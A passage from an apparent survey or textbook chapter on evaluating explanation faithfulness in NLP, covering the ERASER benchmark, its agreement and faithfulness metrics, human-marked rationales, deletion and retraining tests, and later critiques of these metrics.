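FRESH did better than the older system, but a random passage did nearly as well on reading comprehension and not much worse on film reviews. With 100 texts per dataset, a gap of four points could easily be chance. The film review test is also too easy to measure evidence quality well, since almost any continuous 30% of a review shows whether the critic liked the film. Readers found continuous passages easier to read than scattered words, although the predictor often scored as well or better on labels when given scattered words.

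## The ERASER benchmark: seven datasets scored for labels, agreement and faithfulness

Most of the results so far come from short beer reviews. A method that works on them may fail on a medical article of several thousand words, or on a pair of short sentences where the evidence is a single word. DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER to test systems across this range. They converted seven existing datasets with human-marked evidence to a common format, proposed metrics for agreement and faithfulness, and published scores for several baseline systems. They call the table of scores a "results board" rather than a leaderboard because they did not want to rank systems by a single metric.

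### The datasets and their human-marked evidence

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Share marked | Average marked passage in words | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Does a medical trial report that a treatment raises, lowers or does not affect an outcome? | 4,761 | 1.3% | 39.3 | – |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.6% | 110.2 | 0.62 |
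| Movies | Is a film review positive or negative? | 774 | 9.4% | 7.7 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 327 | 20.0% | 31.3 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true? | 303 | 17.4% | 21.5 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose among five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | 26.6% | 7.4 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 16 | 27.3% | 1.8 | 0.74 |

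The word counts include punctuation marks, and the columns on marked text describe the training data. In the first two datasets and in FEVER and MultiRC, the evidence consists of sentences or longer passages. In Movies, CoS-E and e-SNLI, people marked phrases or single words.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between annotators beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. If two people each mark 20% of the words at random, they will agree on 68% of words, mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

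DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement on all the datasets as substantial or better, but the kappas are less comparable than they look in the table. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. For Movies, the researchers compared each of two annotators with the majority vote. With two people, a majority presumably means that both marked the word, so neither can miss a majority word, which fits the average recall of 0.989. The precision of 0.693 is more informative, because it suggests that nearly a third of what each annotator marked was left unmarked by the other. For Evidence Inference, medical professionals marked each article only once, so there is no agreement to report.

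The datasets also differ in how much of the evidence people were asked to mark. One enthusiastic sentence can be enough to show that a review is positive, even if ten others support the same label. DeYoung and colleagues consider the marking in FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI more or less exhaustive already. They collected exhaustive marking for all the test reviews in Movies, but only for part of the test data in BoolQ and Evidence Inference, where annotators needed 21 and 31 minutes per document. In the Movies validation data, marked words made up 7.5% of the text under the original instructions and 19.1% under the exhaustive ones. A system trained on the original marking therefore learns to mark much less text than is marked in the test reviews used to score it.

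### Intersection over union

ERASER accepts partial matches between extracted and human-marked passages, because an exact-match metric would reject a passage with one extra word. It measures overlap with intersection over union (IOU), a measure from computer vision that divides the number of words two passages share by the number of words that appear in either. An extracted passage counts as a match if its IOU with some human-marked passage is above 0.5, and the matches then give a precision, a recall and an F1. ERASER reports this IOU F1 next to the ordinary word-level F1.

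In the ten-word film review, people marked "romance was enchanting". If a system extracts "the romance was enchanting", the two passages share three of the four words in their union, so the IOU is 0.75 and the passage is a match. If the system extracts only "romance" and "enchanting", each word is a separate passage with an IOU of 1/3, so neither is a match and IOU F1 is 0. Word F1 is 0.80, because the system found two of the three marked words and nothing else. IOU F1 penalises scattered selections heavily, which may be right if people will read the evidence, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean the system picked the wrong words.

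### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For faithfulness, ERASER compares the model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on altered versions. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label after reading text *x*, and let *r* be the evidence. Then:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose a classifier gives the ten-word review a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and two methods offer different evidence for that prediction:

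| Evidence | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only the evidence | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "romance was enchanting" | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "plot is thin" | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Good evidence has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after "plot is thin" was removed, so those words were probably not its reason for predicting "positive". Neither formula uses the correct label or the human-marked evidence, so both also work on wrong predictions. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that they measure how well evidence coheres with the model's behaviour, not whether it meets an external standard.

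For attribution methods, ERASER repeats the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results, so that the score doesn't rely on a single cutoff. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Suppose removing these words from a 100-word review lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.80, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.30. The five falls add up to 1.42, an average of 0.28. DeYoung and colleagues' printed formula has six terms, apparently including one for removing nothing, which would make the score 0.24. ferret averages only over the cutoffs and skips any cutoff that selects the same words as the one before. This happens often in short texts. In a 16-word text, for example, 1% and 5% are both less than one word.

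The name "sufficiency" causes more confusion than the denominator, because a lower score is better in ERASER, whereas in ordinary English more sufficient evidence is better. Some researchers reverse the formula and report 1 minus the fall in confidence, so that "romance was enchanting" would score 0.95 instead of 0.05. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) cites ERASER for the view that a faithful explanation should have high sufficiency, which is true only of the reversed version. *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of the Python toolkit EvalxNLP, marks its variant of sufficiency as better when lower but gives a formula under which higher is better. Readers therefore need to know which formula was used to tell which system did better.

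### Where label scores and evidence scores differ

DeYoung and colleagues tested two designs that extract evidence and then predict the label from it. The first, from Lei and colleagues, trains a selector and a predictor jointly. DeYoung's team trained one version on labels alone and another that also used human-marked evidence to train the selector. The second design is a pipeline in which one model learns from human-marked evidence what to extract and a separate model learns to predict the label from evidence. DeYoung's team did not measure sufficiency or comprehensiveness for either design because the predictor sees only the extracted words. This leaves open whether the selector signals the label through its choice of words.

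The label score below is accuracy for CoS-E and macro-F1 over classes for the rest.

| Dataset | System | Label score | IOU F1 | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Selector, labels only | 0.920 | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| | Selector, with marked evidence | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| | BERT pipeline | 0.860 | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| MultiRC | Selector, labels only | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Selector, with marked evidence | 0.655 | 0.271 | 0.456 |
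| | BERT pipeline | 0.633 | 0.416 | 0.412 |
| CoS-E | Selector, labels only | 0.476 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Selector, with marked evidence | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.331 |
| | BERT pipeline | 0.344 | 0.389 | 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | Selector, labels only | 0.903 | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| | Selector, with marked evidence | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| | BERT pipeline | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| FEVER | Selector, labels only | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
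| | Selector, with marked evidence | 0.719 | 0.218 | 0.234 |
| | Older pipeline, without BERT | 0.691 | 0.540 | 0.523 |
| | BERT pipeline | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.812 |

On Movies, the main conflict is between the two evidence metrics, IOU F1 and word F1. The selector trained on labels alone has the best label score (0.920) and the best word F1 of any system on that dataset, but its IOU F1 is almost zero. It probably picked scattered words, many of which lay inside passages that people had marked. Adding marked evidence to its training raised IOU F1 tenfold but lowered word F1, perhaps because the training highlights were much sparser than the exhaustive ones in the test set.

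Agreement with human evidence and label accuracy conflict more clearly on CoS-E. The pipeline's evidence is much closer to what people marked, with a word F1 of 0.519 against the selector's 0.331, but it answers 34.4% of questions correctly and the selector answers 47.7%. Random guessing would get 20%. On e-SNLI the two systems extract almost equally good evidence, yet their label scores are 18 points apart, so good evidence evidently doesn't guarantee that the predictor will use it well.

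Adding marked evidence to the selector's training is perhaps the best test of whether better agreement goes with better prediction, because the architecture stays the same. On CoS-E, word F1 rose from 0 to 0.331 while accuracy rose by 0.1 points. On MultiRC and FEVER, word F1 also rose from zero, and label scores moved by less than a point. DeYoung and colleagues report that better agreement did not seem strongly correlated with better prediction, and that training without marked evidence broke down on MultiRC and CoS-E. The selector can't have simply kept the whole text on those two datasets, because it would then have captured every marked word and scored above zero. The predictor must have found the label in words that nobody marked, or in the question or answer options if it always received those.

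On FEVER, the BERT pipeline has the best result on every score. The comparison is less fair than before, because the researchers could not run the selector with BERT on the larger datasets. They used GloVe instead, a fixed table that gives each word the same numerical representation in every context. The older pipeline also used GloVe, and compared with it, the selector again scores higher on labels (0.719 against 0.691) and much lower on evidence (0.234 against 0.523). BERT seems to have improved both parts of the pipeline enough to hide the conflict between labels and evidence.

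When they announced the benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues wrote that many models were close to human performance on the labels but far behind in explaining their predictions. The gap between people and models in identifying evidence varies widely between datasets. In the agreement study, people reached a word F1 of 0.871 on FEVER, not far above the pipeline's 0.812. On Movies, people reached 0.799 and the best system reached 0.322.

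### Does extracting whole sentences explain the gap?

DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the selector's better label scores may be an artefact of how much text each system can pick. The pipeline can extract only sentences, while the selector can take any set of words. This explanation fits some of the datasets better than others. Leaving out the datasets where the selector lacked BERT, there are four comparisons:

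| Dataset | Selector's lead in label score over the pipeline | Pipeline limited to sentences? |
|---|---|---|
| Movies | 5.4 points | Yes |
| MultiRC | 2.2 points | Yes |
| CoS-E | 13.3 points | No |
| e-SNLI | 18.4 points | No |

According to a note to the results table, the pipeline classified individual words, not sentences, on CoS-E and e-SNLI, so the restriction to sentences can't explain the two largest gaps.

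The explanation is plausible for Movies. A review has about 37 sentences of 21 words each. In the exhaustively marked validation reviews, people marked about 148 words per review, in passages averaging 12.8 words. If the pipeline extracted one sentence per review and that sentence contained one such passage, it would get 12.8 words right out of 21 extracted and 148 marked. That gives a word F1 of 0.15, close to the reported 0.145. If the pipeline did extract about one sentence, a label score of 0.860 from a thirty-seventh of the text is quite good, and the low evidence score mostly reflects how little it extracted.

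On MultiRC, the human-marked evidence consists of sentences, so extracting whole sentences doesn't lower a system's score. Extracting too few still could, because the questions are designed to require more than one.

The pipeline's training may account for more of the gap on CoS-E and e-SNLI. Its predictor trains on human-marked evidence, but at test time it receives whatever the first model extracts, which may be incomplete or mistaken. Lei and colleagues' design trains the selector and predictor together, so the predictor adapts to the kind of selections it will receive at test time.

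The rules for marking e-SNLI could make this mismatch worse. When the second sentence followed from the first (the premise), annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise. For contradictions they had to mark words in both sentences, and for neutral pairs they could mark words only in the second. A predictor trained on these highlights can learn to label a pair neutral whenever nothing in the premise is marked, without understanding either sentence. This shortcut fails when a model does the marking and picks a premise word in a neutral pair. DeYoung and colleagues did not test this, but one could train the predictor on the first model's output instead of the human highlights and see whether the 18-point gap shrinks.

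### Attention, LIME and random scores

The second set of baselines processes the whole text and then scores each word. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier and applied several attribution methods to it, so the label score is the same for all methods and only the explanations differ. The methods include attention weights, simple gradients and LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The researchers also gave words random scores for comparison.

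| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | LIME | Random | Comprehensiveness: attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movies | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
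| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention has the highest AUPRC on five datasets, while LIME has higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention may provide plausible but not faithful explanations, in line with earlier work. They suggest this is because the network has already mixed information from the whole text into each word's representation by the time it computes attention weights. A large weight on "enchanting" may therefore reflect information from elsewhere in the review.

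Evidence Inference seems to provide the most dramatic support, but this result may be misleading. Attention's AUPRC is 36 times that of random scores, yet removing its top words affects the classifier no more than removing random ones. Straight-line interpolation across tied scores could have inflated the AUPRC. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, found that problem in several of the ten tools they examined. If attention gave every word in an article the same weight, and marked words made up 0.014 of the text, as the random score suggests, the area would be (1 + 0.014) / 2, or 0.507, close to the reported 0.506.

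The same calculation for BoolQ gives 0.537, a rougher match to the reported 0.525. Equal weights would also explain why removing the top words has no more effect than removing random ones. This explanation remains a conjecture without the word scores and the code that produced the table. Even without equal weights, the Evidence Inference classifier would be a poor test of faithfulness. Its macro-F1 over the three classes was only 0.429, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that differences between methods tend to be marginal when the classifier is weak.

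The Movies dataset is better evidence for their conclusion. The classifier had a label score of 0.970. Attention agreed better with people, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against LIME's 0.280. LIME was better at finding words whose removal changed the prediction, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against attention's 0.129. Attention's comprehensiveness was still more than twice that of random scores, so it was related to the prediction, though less faithful than LIME by this test.

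LIME has an advantage in this comparison because both it and the metric delete words to measure their importance. But simple gradients, which don't delete anything, also had higher comprehensiveness than attention on every dataset, so LIME's similarity to the metric doesn't fully explain attention's lower scores.

LIME on CoS-E shows the opposite combination from attention on Movies. It agrees with people less than random scores do (0.544 against 0.594), yet its comprehensiveness is three times as high as theirs. The classifier may have relied on words in the answer options while people highlighted words in the question. LIME's scores would then be accurate, and agreement would be low because the classifier doesn't reason as people do. The random baseline is strangely high given that people marked only 27% of the words, possibly because the scoring covered only part of the input. Attention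 beats it by 0.012, so AUPRC barely separates any of the methods from chance on this dataset.

Plausibility and faithfulness don't always conflict. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME has both the highest AUPRC and the highest comprehensiveness. On e-SNLI, attention has worse sufficiency than random scores (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

### ERASER's metrics in later software

ERASER's agreement metrics are still in use, though software doesn't always compute them the same way. The *EvalxNLP* toolkit (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes IOU F1, word F1 and AUPRC. According to the formula in its documentation, it calculates one IOU for all the evidence in a document and reports the share of documents that reach 0.5. ferret returns the IOU without applying a threshold. When a system extracts "romance" and "enchanting" from the ten-word review, ERASER's passage-by-passage rule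 gives 0, EvalxNLP gives 1 and ferret gives 0.67.

Dhaini and colleagues replaced the original faithfulness metrics, arguing that deleting words completely gives inaccurate measurements. Their soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness randomly mask words' numerical representations, to an extent that depends on each word's importance score. They tested a single fine-tuned classifier on the Movies data. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, did best on the soft metrics. SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution across many combinations of other words, agreed best with the human-marked evidence. The most plausible method was therefore again not the most faithful, this time with newer metrics and a different model.

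Other researchers have kept ERASER's deletion test but changed the scale. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the best possible score depends on the model as well as on the explanation. Their example uses two models that add up four inputs, all equal to 1, with different weights:

| Weights | Comprehensiveness of a perfect explanation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
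| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The score is the average drop in output as inputs are removed one at a time, in order of importance. For the first model, the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The second model scores better only because it concentrates its weight on one input. The two explanations are equally faithful, since both list their model's true weights.

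The same thing happens with real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the best achievable comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues rescale each score so that the worst possible ordering of the words gets 0 and the best gets 1. Ten words already have 3,628,800 orderings, so they use an approximate search for all but very short texts. They have released the method as a Python package. Rescaling often changed which model appeared more faithful but largely preserved the order of attribution methods within a model. ERASER's comparison of attention with LIME on Movies is within a single classifier, but its comprehensiveness scores for different datasets come from different classifiers. LIME's scores of 0.437 on e-SNLI and 0.187 on Movies therefore don't show that it is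 more faithful on e-SNLI.

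## Human-marked evidence put through the faithfulness tests

Human-marked evidence has so far served as the reference for judging what systems extract, but it can also be tested like any other explanation, by keeping or deleting the marked words and recording how the model's confidence changes. Carton, Rathore and Tan did this on six datasets in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* and found that human-marked evidence often scores badly, so a system that marked exactly the same words as people could look unfaithful.

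Movies, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI, four of the six datasets, come from ERASER. The fifth, SST, consists of film review snippets, whose evidence the researchers derived by rule from sentiment ratings of each phrase. The sixth, WikiAttack, consists of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, and 1,049 of these comments have marked evidence. Carton and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier: logistic regression, random forests (many decision trees that vote), an LSTM (a recurrent network) and RoBERTa (a pretrained model similar to BERT). They reversed sufficiency, defining it as 1 minus the fall in confidence, so higher is better for both of their scores.

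RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier, yet on five of the six datasets the marked evidence was less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. Its comprehensiveness scores were between 0.3 and 0.5, and those of the simpler models were far lower. Four of their examples show how differently the scores can go wrong:

| Dataset | Text | What people marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
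|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Article on the album *No Way Out*, with a claim that it came out in 1997 | The release date, without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| WikiAttack | A comment with two insults | One of the insults | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| e-SNLI | A man "sits" on a couch; the man is "laying" down on it | "sits" and "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| WikiAttack | A polite comment | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 |

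In the FEVER example, the marked passage says that "it" was released in 1997 but leaves out the words that identify "it". A person who has just read the article doesn't notice the gap, but a model that receives only the marked words lacks that context.

The e-SNLI scores seem to describe this model correctly, although Carton and colleagues blame the metric for them, on the grounds that "sits" and "laying" settle the label and the model hasn't learned the rule. The model depended on those two words, since removing them destroyed its confidence, but it also needed the words around them. The evidence therefore justifies the label but only partly explains the prediction.

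### Redundancy

The comment with two insults is an example of redundancy. Suppose a film review reads: "The romance was enchanting. The script was enchanting too. I left enchanted." A classifier gives the review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and would give the same probability if it saw any one of the three sentences alone. With none of them, it gives 0.50. An annotator marks only "romance was enchanting", which is reasonable because that phrase is enough to justify the label.

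With only the marked phrase, the probability is still 0.95, so sufficiency is perfect. Without it, the other two sentences keep the probability at 0.95, so comprehensiveness is 0. If the annotator had marked all three statements of praise, comprehensiveness would be 0.45. The first phrase is equally good evidence in both cases, and comprehensiveness changes only because of what else the annotator marked.

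Incomplete marking doesn't always have such a large effect. Movies annotators weren't asked to mark all the evidence, but the dataset had the second-highest comprehensiveness score of the six datasets for RoBERTa.

A high score can also be misleading. If someone marked the entire review, both scores would be excellent, although most of the marked words would be irrelevant. To detect this, Carton and colleagues draw fidelity curves. They drop a random share of the marked words from the evidence, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and recalculate both scores at each step. Dropped words go back into the unmarked text, where the model can still use them.

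The table shows how this separates four kinds of evidence. In each case, the classifier starts at 0.95 with the evidence alone and 0.50 with the rest of the text, and then one marked item goes back into the rest.

| Marked evidence | Evidence alone | Rest of the text | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three phrases of praise, each enough by itself | 0.95 | 0.95 | Redundancy: only comprehensiveness falls |
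| "not" and "bad", which work only together | 0.50 | 0.50 | Dependency: only sufficiency falls |
| One phrase of praise and many filler words, one of which goes back | 0.95 | 0.50 | Irrelevance: neither falls |
| One phrase of praise | 0.50 | 0.95 | Brevity: both fall |

Real curves fall quickly or slowly rather than all at once. For Movies, SST and WikiAttack, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fast, which indicates redundancy, evidently because people repeat themselves when they praise or insult. For e-SNLI and MultiRC the pattern was mostly dependency, which makes sense for MultiRC because its questions require several sentences. On FEVER both scores fell fast. Carton and colleagues call this irrelevance, but by their own key it is brevity, which fits the single short passages that people marked in that dataset.

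### Correcting for the model's baseline

The polite comment in WikiAttack has no marked words at all, yet its sufficiency is 0.971. The model's default is to predict "no attack", so an empty text gets nearly the same confidence as the full comment. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing both scores with the model's output on an empty text. Let *p* be the probability of the originally predicted label. If none of the deletions raises it, their corrected scores reduce to:

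corrected sufficiency = (*p*(evidence) − *p*(empty)) / (*p*(full text) − *p*(empty))

corrected comprehensiveness = (*p*(full text) − *p*(rest)) / (*p*(full text) − *p*(empty))

Suppose two classifiers both give 0.95 for the full text and 0.93 for the evidence. Their uncorrected sufficiency is 0.98. If the first gives 0.92 for an empty text and the second gives 0.50, the corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.96. The first classifier's score is lower because the evidence raised its output by only 0.01 over the empty text.

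On WikiAttack, the correction removed most of the apparent sufficiency of evidence for "no attack". On FEVER, deleting the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but this difference disappeared after the correction. Movies and MultiRC each had a similar difference between classes that remained after the correction, so the model's default prediction can't explain it.

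The correction also reversed the tendency of weaker models to have better sufficiency. If a classifier is never very confident, its confidence can't drop much, so its uncorrected sufficiency is high whatever the evidence. However, the correction can inflate scores when it divides by a small number. The logistic regression on SST often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, and its corrected comprehensiveness was very high. The scores can also keep changing during training after accuracy has settled, so a small difference between two models may depend on when training stopped.

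### Two tests of two different claims

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite order. Take the sentence "It was not bad", to which a classifier gives a probability of 0.90 of being positive:

| Evidence | Probability with only the evidence | Fall | Probability without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
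| "not bad" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In "It was not bad", highlighting "not bad" is better by sufficiency because the two words carry the meaning, while highlighting only "not" is better by comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves "It was bad". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts don't mean that one of the metrics is faulty. A highlighted phrase may mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to support it, and the highlighting doesn't show which. They think the purpose of the explanation should determine which metric to use.

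One example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. The notice is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants see where they fell short. An explanation can be accurate for one of these purposes but leave out something that matters for the other.

### Are texts with missing words a fair test?

Removing "not bad" leaves only "It was", which does not resemble a review. The classifier was trained on whole reviews, not such fragments, so its output on them is hard to interpret.

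In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on intact pictures to 0.5% on these, but a new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like them.

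Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't think this is quite enough to reject deletion tests. If a particular trained model loses confidence when words are removed, the removal is clearly the cause. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike any in training, the output depends heavily on things nobody wants explained, such as the random numbers with which training began.

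They give the example of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, one replaces it with a mask symbol and compares the outputs. But the symbol never occurred in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it is close to arbitrary.

How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from two datasets in five ways and measured accuracy. Replacing words with a mask symbol or making the network ignore them lowered accuracy the least. Cutting them out, as Carton and colleagues did, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than making the network ignore them.

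### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' reply to the problem is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test picture with an attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share, say 30%, with a constant colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and compare this with removing random pixels.

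If accuracy falls further than it does with random removal, the method found something informative. Several popular methods did no better than random.

The most obvious drawback is computing time. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and averaged five training runs for each result. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods on a small image collection, and left out the larger ImageNet for that reason. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another drawback, a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

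Retraining doesn't solve redundancy either. In the review that says "enchanting" three times, a new model can still learn from the second and third mentions after the first is removed. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, masking words in several rounds and retraining each time. They scored the words again in each round, so a method could pick up the second mention once the first was masked. They tested four attribution methods on eight datasets and found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

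The more basic problem is that the retrained model isn't the one whose prediction needed explaining. Retraining measures how much information the removed words carried, which is a fact about the data.

To judge human-marked evidence, Carton and colleagues compared RoBERTa's accuracy on full texts with its accuracy on the marked evidence alone, both with and without retraining on such evidence. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate on the evidence alone in at least one of these two conditions. Sufficiency scores poorly predicted whether accuracy would improve. Without retraining, MultiRC had a sufficiency of 0.85 and SST had almost the same score, but using only the evidence raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST.

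Retraining helped most on e-SNLI. Some of that gain may come from the marking rules, which can reveal the label. People marked close to 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other but only 16% in neutral pairs.

### Training models to accept missing words

Another reply is to train the model on incomplete texts from the start, so that the model being explained is also the one being tested. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to the training data, with only 5% to 50% of its words left. This cost 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets, and made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. The faithfulness scores then changed a good deal. The table shows the comprehensiveness of LIME, in percentage points:

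| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with missing words |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 |

On FEVER, the score fell by about a third. Hase and colleagues conclude that the scores of ordinary models are inflated because it is easy to find deletions that confuse them. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model trained to predict the label from 5% of the words may also have learned to use more of the redundant clues in a text. Its comprehensiveness would then be lower because it relies less on any one phrase.

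Training can also change how the methods rank. Anchors, a method that searches for a small set of words that nearly always fixes the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME on SNLI with ordinary training. When the model was given only the evidence, its confidence fell by 11.9 points for Anchors and 20.0 for LIME. After training with missing words, LIME had the smaller drop, at 27.1 points against 31.0 for Anchors.

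Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the share of words that can be missing to anything from none to all. When they adapt RoBERTa to a task, they leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words in each text of the other half. They report no loss of accuracy on 16 datasets. They also test the models with every word masked, when a model should be at least as accurate as always choosing the most common label. Their models matched that baseline, while ordinarily trained models fell below it.

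Their training needed about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa were unstable on two synthetic datasets. It also requires a model that already has a mask symbol, which most text-generating models lack. Because this training has to be chosen in advance, it doesn't help an auditor who must explain a finished model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) nonetheless makes such training part of its definition of faithfulness, so a removal test counts only if the model's training included texts altered in that way.

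### Does sufficient evidence help a model learn?

Directing a model's attention to marked phrases during training might improve it if those phrases are enough for it to predict the label. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this on 14 tasks from six datasets. The tasks included sentiment, hate speech and argument detection, and some that the researchers built from existing annotations, such as detecting whether a sentence mentions a person.

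The experiment used four models of similar size: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. The training loss had an extra term that penalised the model when its attention weights differed from the human marking. The test texts had no marking. Average label scores rose on six of the 14 tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. BERT gained most when it had to recognise arguments on topics absent from its training data. Its F1 on those topics was 1.14 times its F1 after ordinary training, compared with 1.01 times on familiar topics.

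Sufficiency did not predict where these gains occurred. For BERT, datasets with more sufficient evidence tended to gain more, but with only six datasets, the correlation of −0.49 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33). The correlation was weak or absent for the other models. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to find the marked words.

For individual texts, the relation even seemed to be reversed, as BERT and GPT-Neo were more often right on the texts where the marked evidence was least sufficient. Kamp and colleagues infer that the sufficiency score mainly captures how the surrounding words interact with the evidence, and propose renaming it "contextual impact".

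Arithmetic may explain some of this pattern. They appear to measure the fall in the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted label. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, that probability can fall by up to 0.95 when only the evidence remains. If the model is wrong and gives the correct label 0.10, it can fall by only 0.10. Large falls will then occur mostly on texts that the model gets right, whatever the quality of the evidence.

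Several people had marked each text in the hate speech data, which allowed one more comparison. Evidence that included every word marked by anyone was more sufficient for all four models than evidence limited to the words that everyone marked, and training on it helped more in most cases. But it also contained more words, which alone tends to raise sufficiency.

### Testing the metrics on models with known reasons

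These disputes would be easier to settle if we knew what a model had relied on and could check a metric against it. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) offers a measure for this called diagnosticity, which is the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations above the other.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit language models so that the reason for an answer is known. They make one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good metric should score the explanation "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer".

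They applied seven metrics for free-written explanations to two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, on four tasks. Choosing at random would give a diagnosticity of 0.5. One metric replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and measures how the prediction changes. On fact checking, its diagnosticity was 0.82 with Qwen and 0.28 with Gemma, so with Gemma it usually gave the wrong explanation the higher score. The most consistent metric rewords the reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. Its diagnosticity was above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and task, but never higher than 0.61, and the difference from chance was statistically significant in only five.

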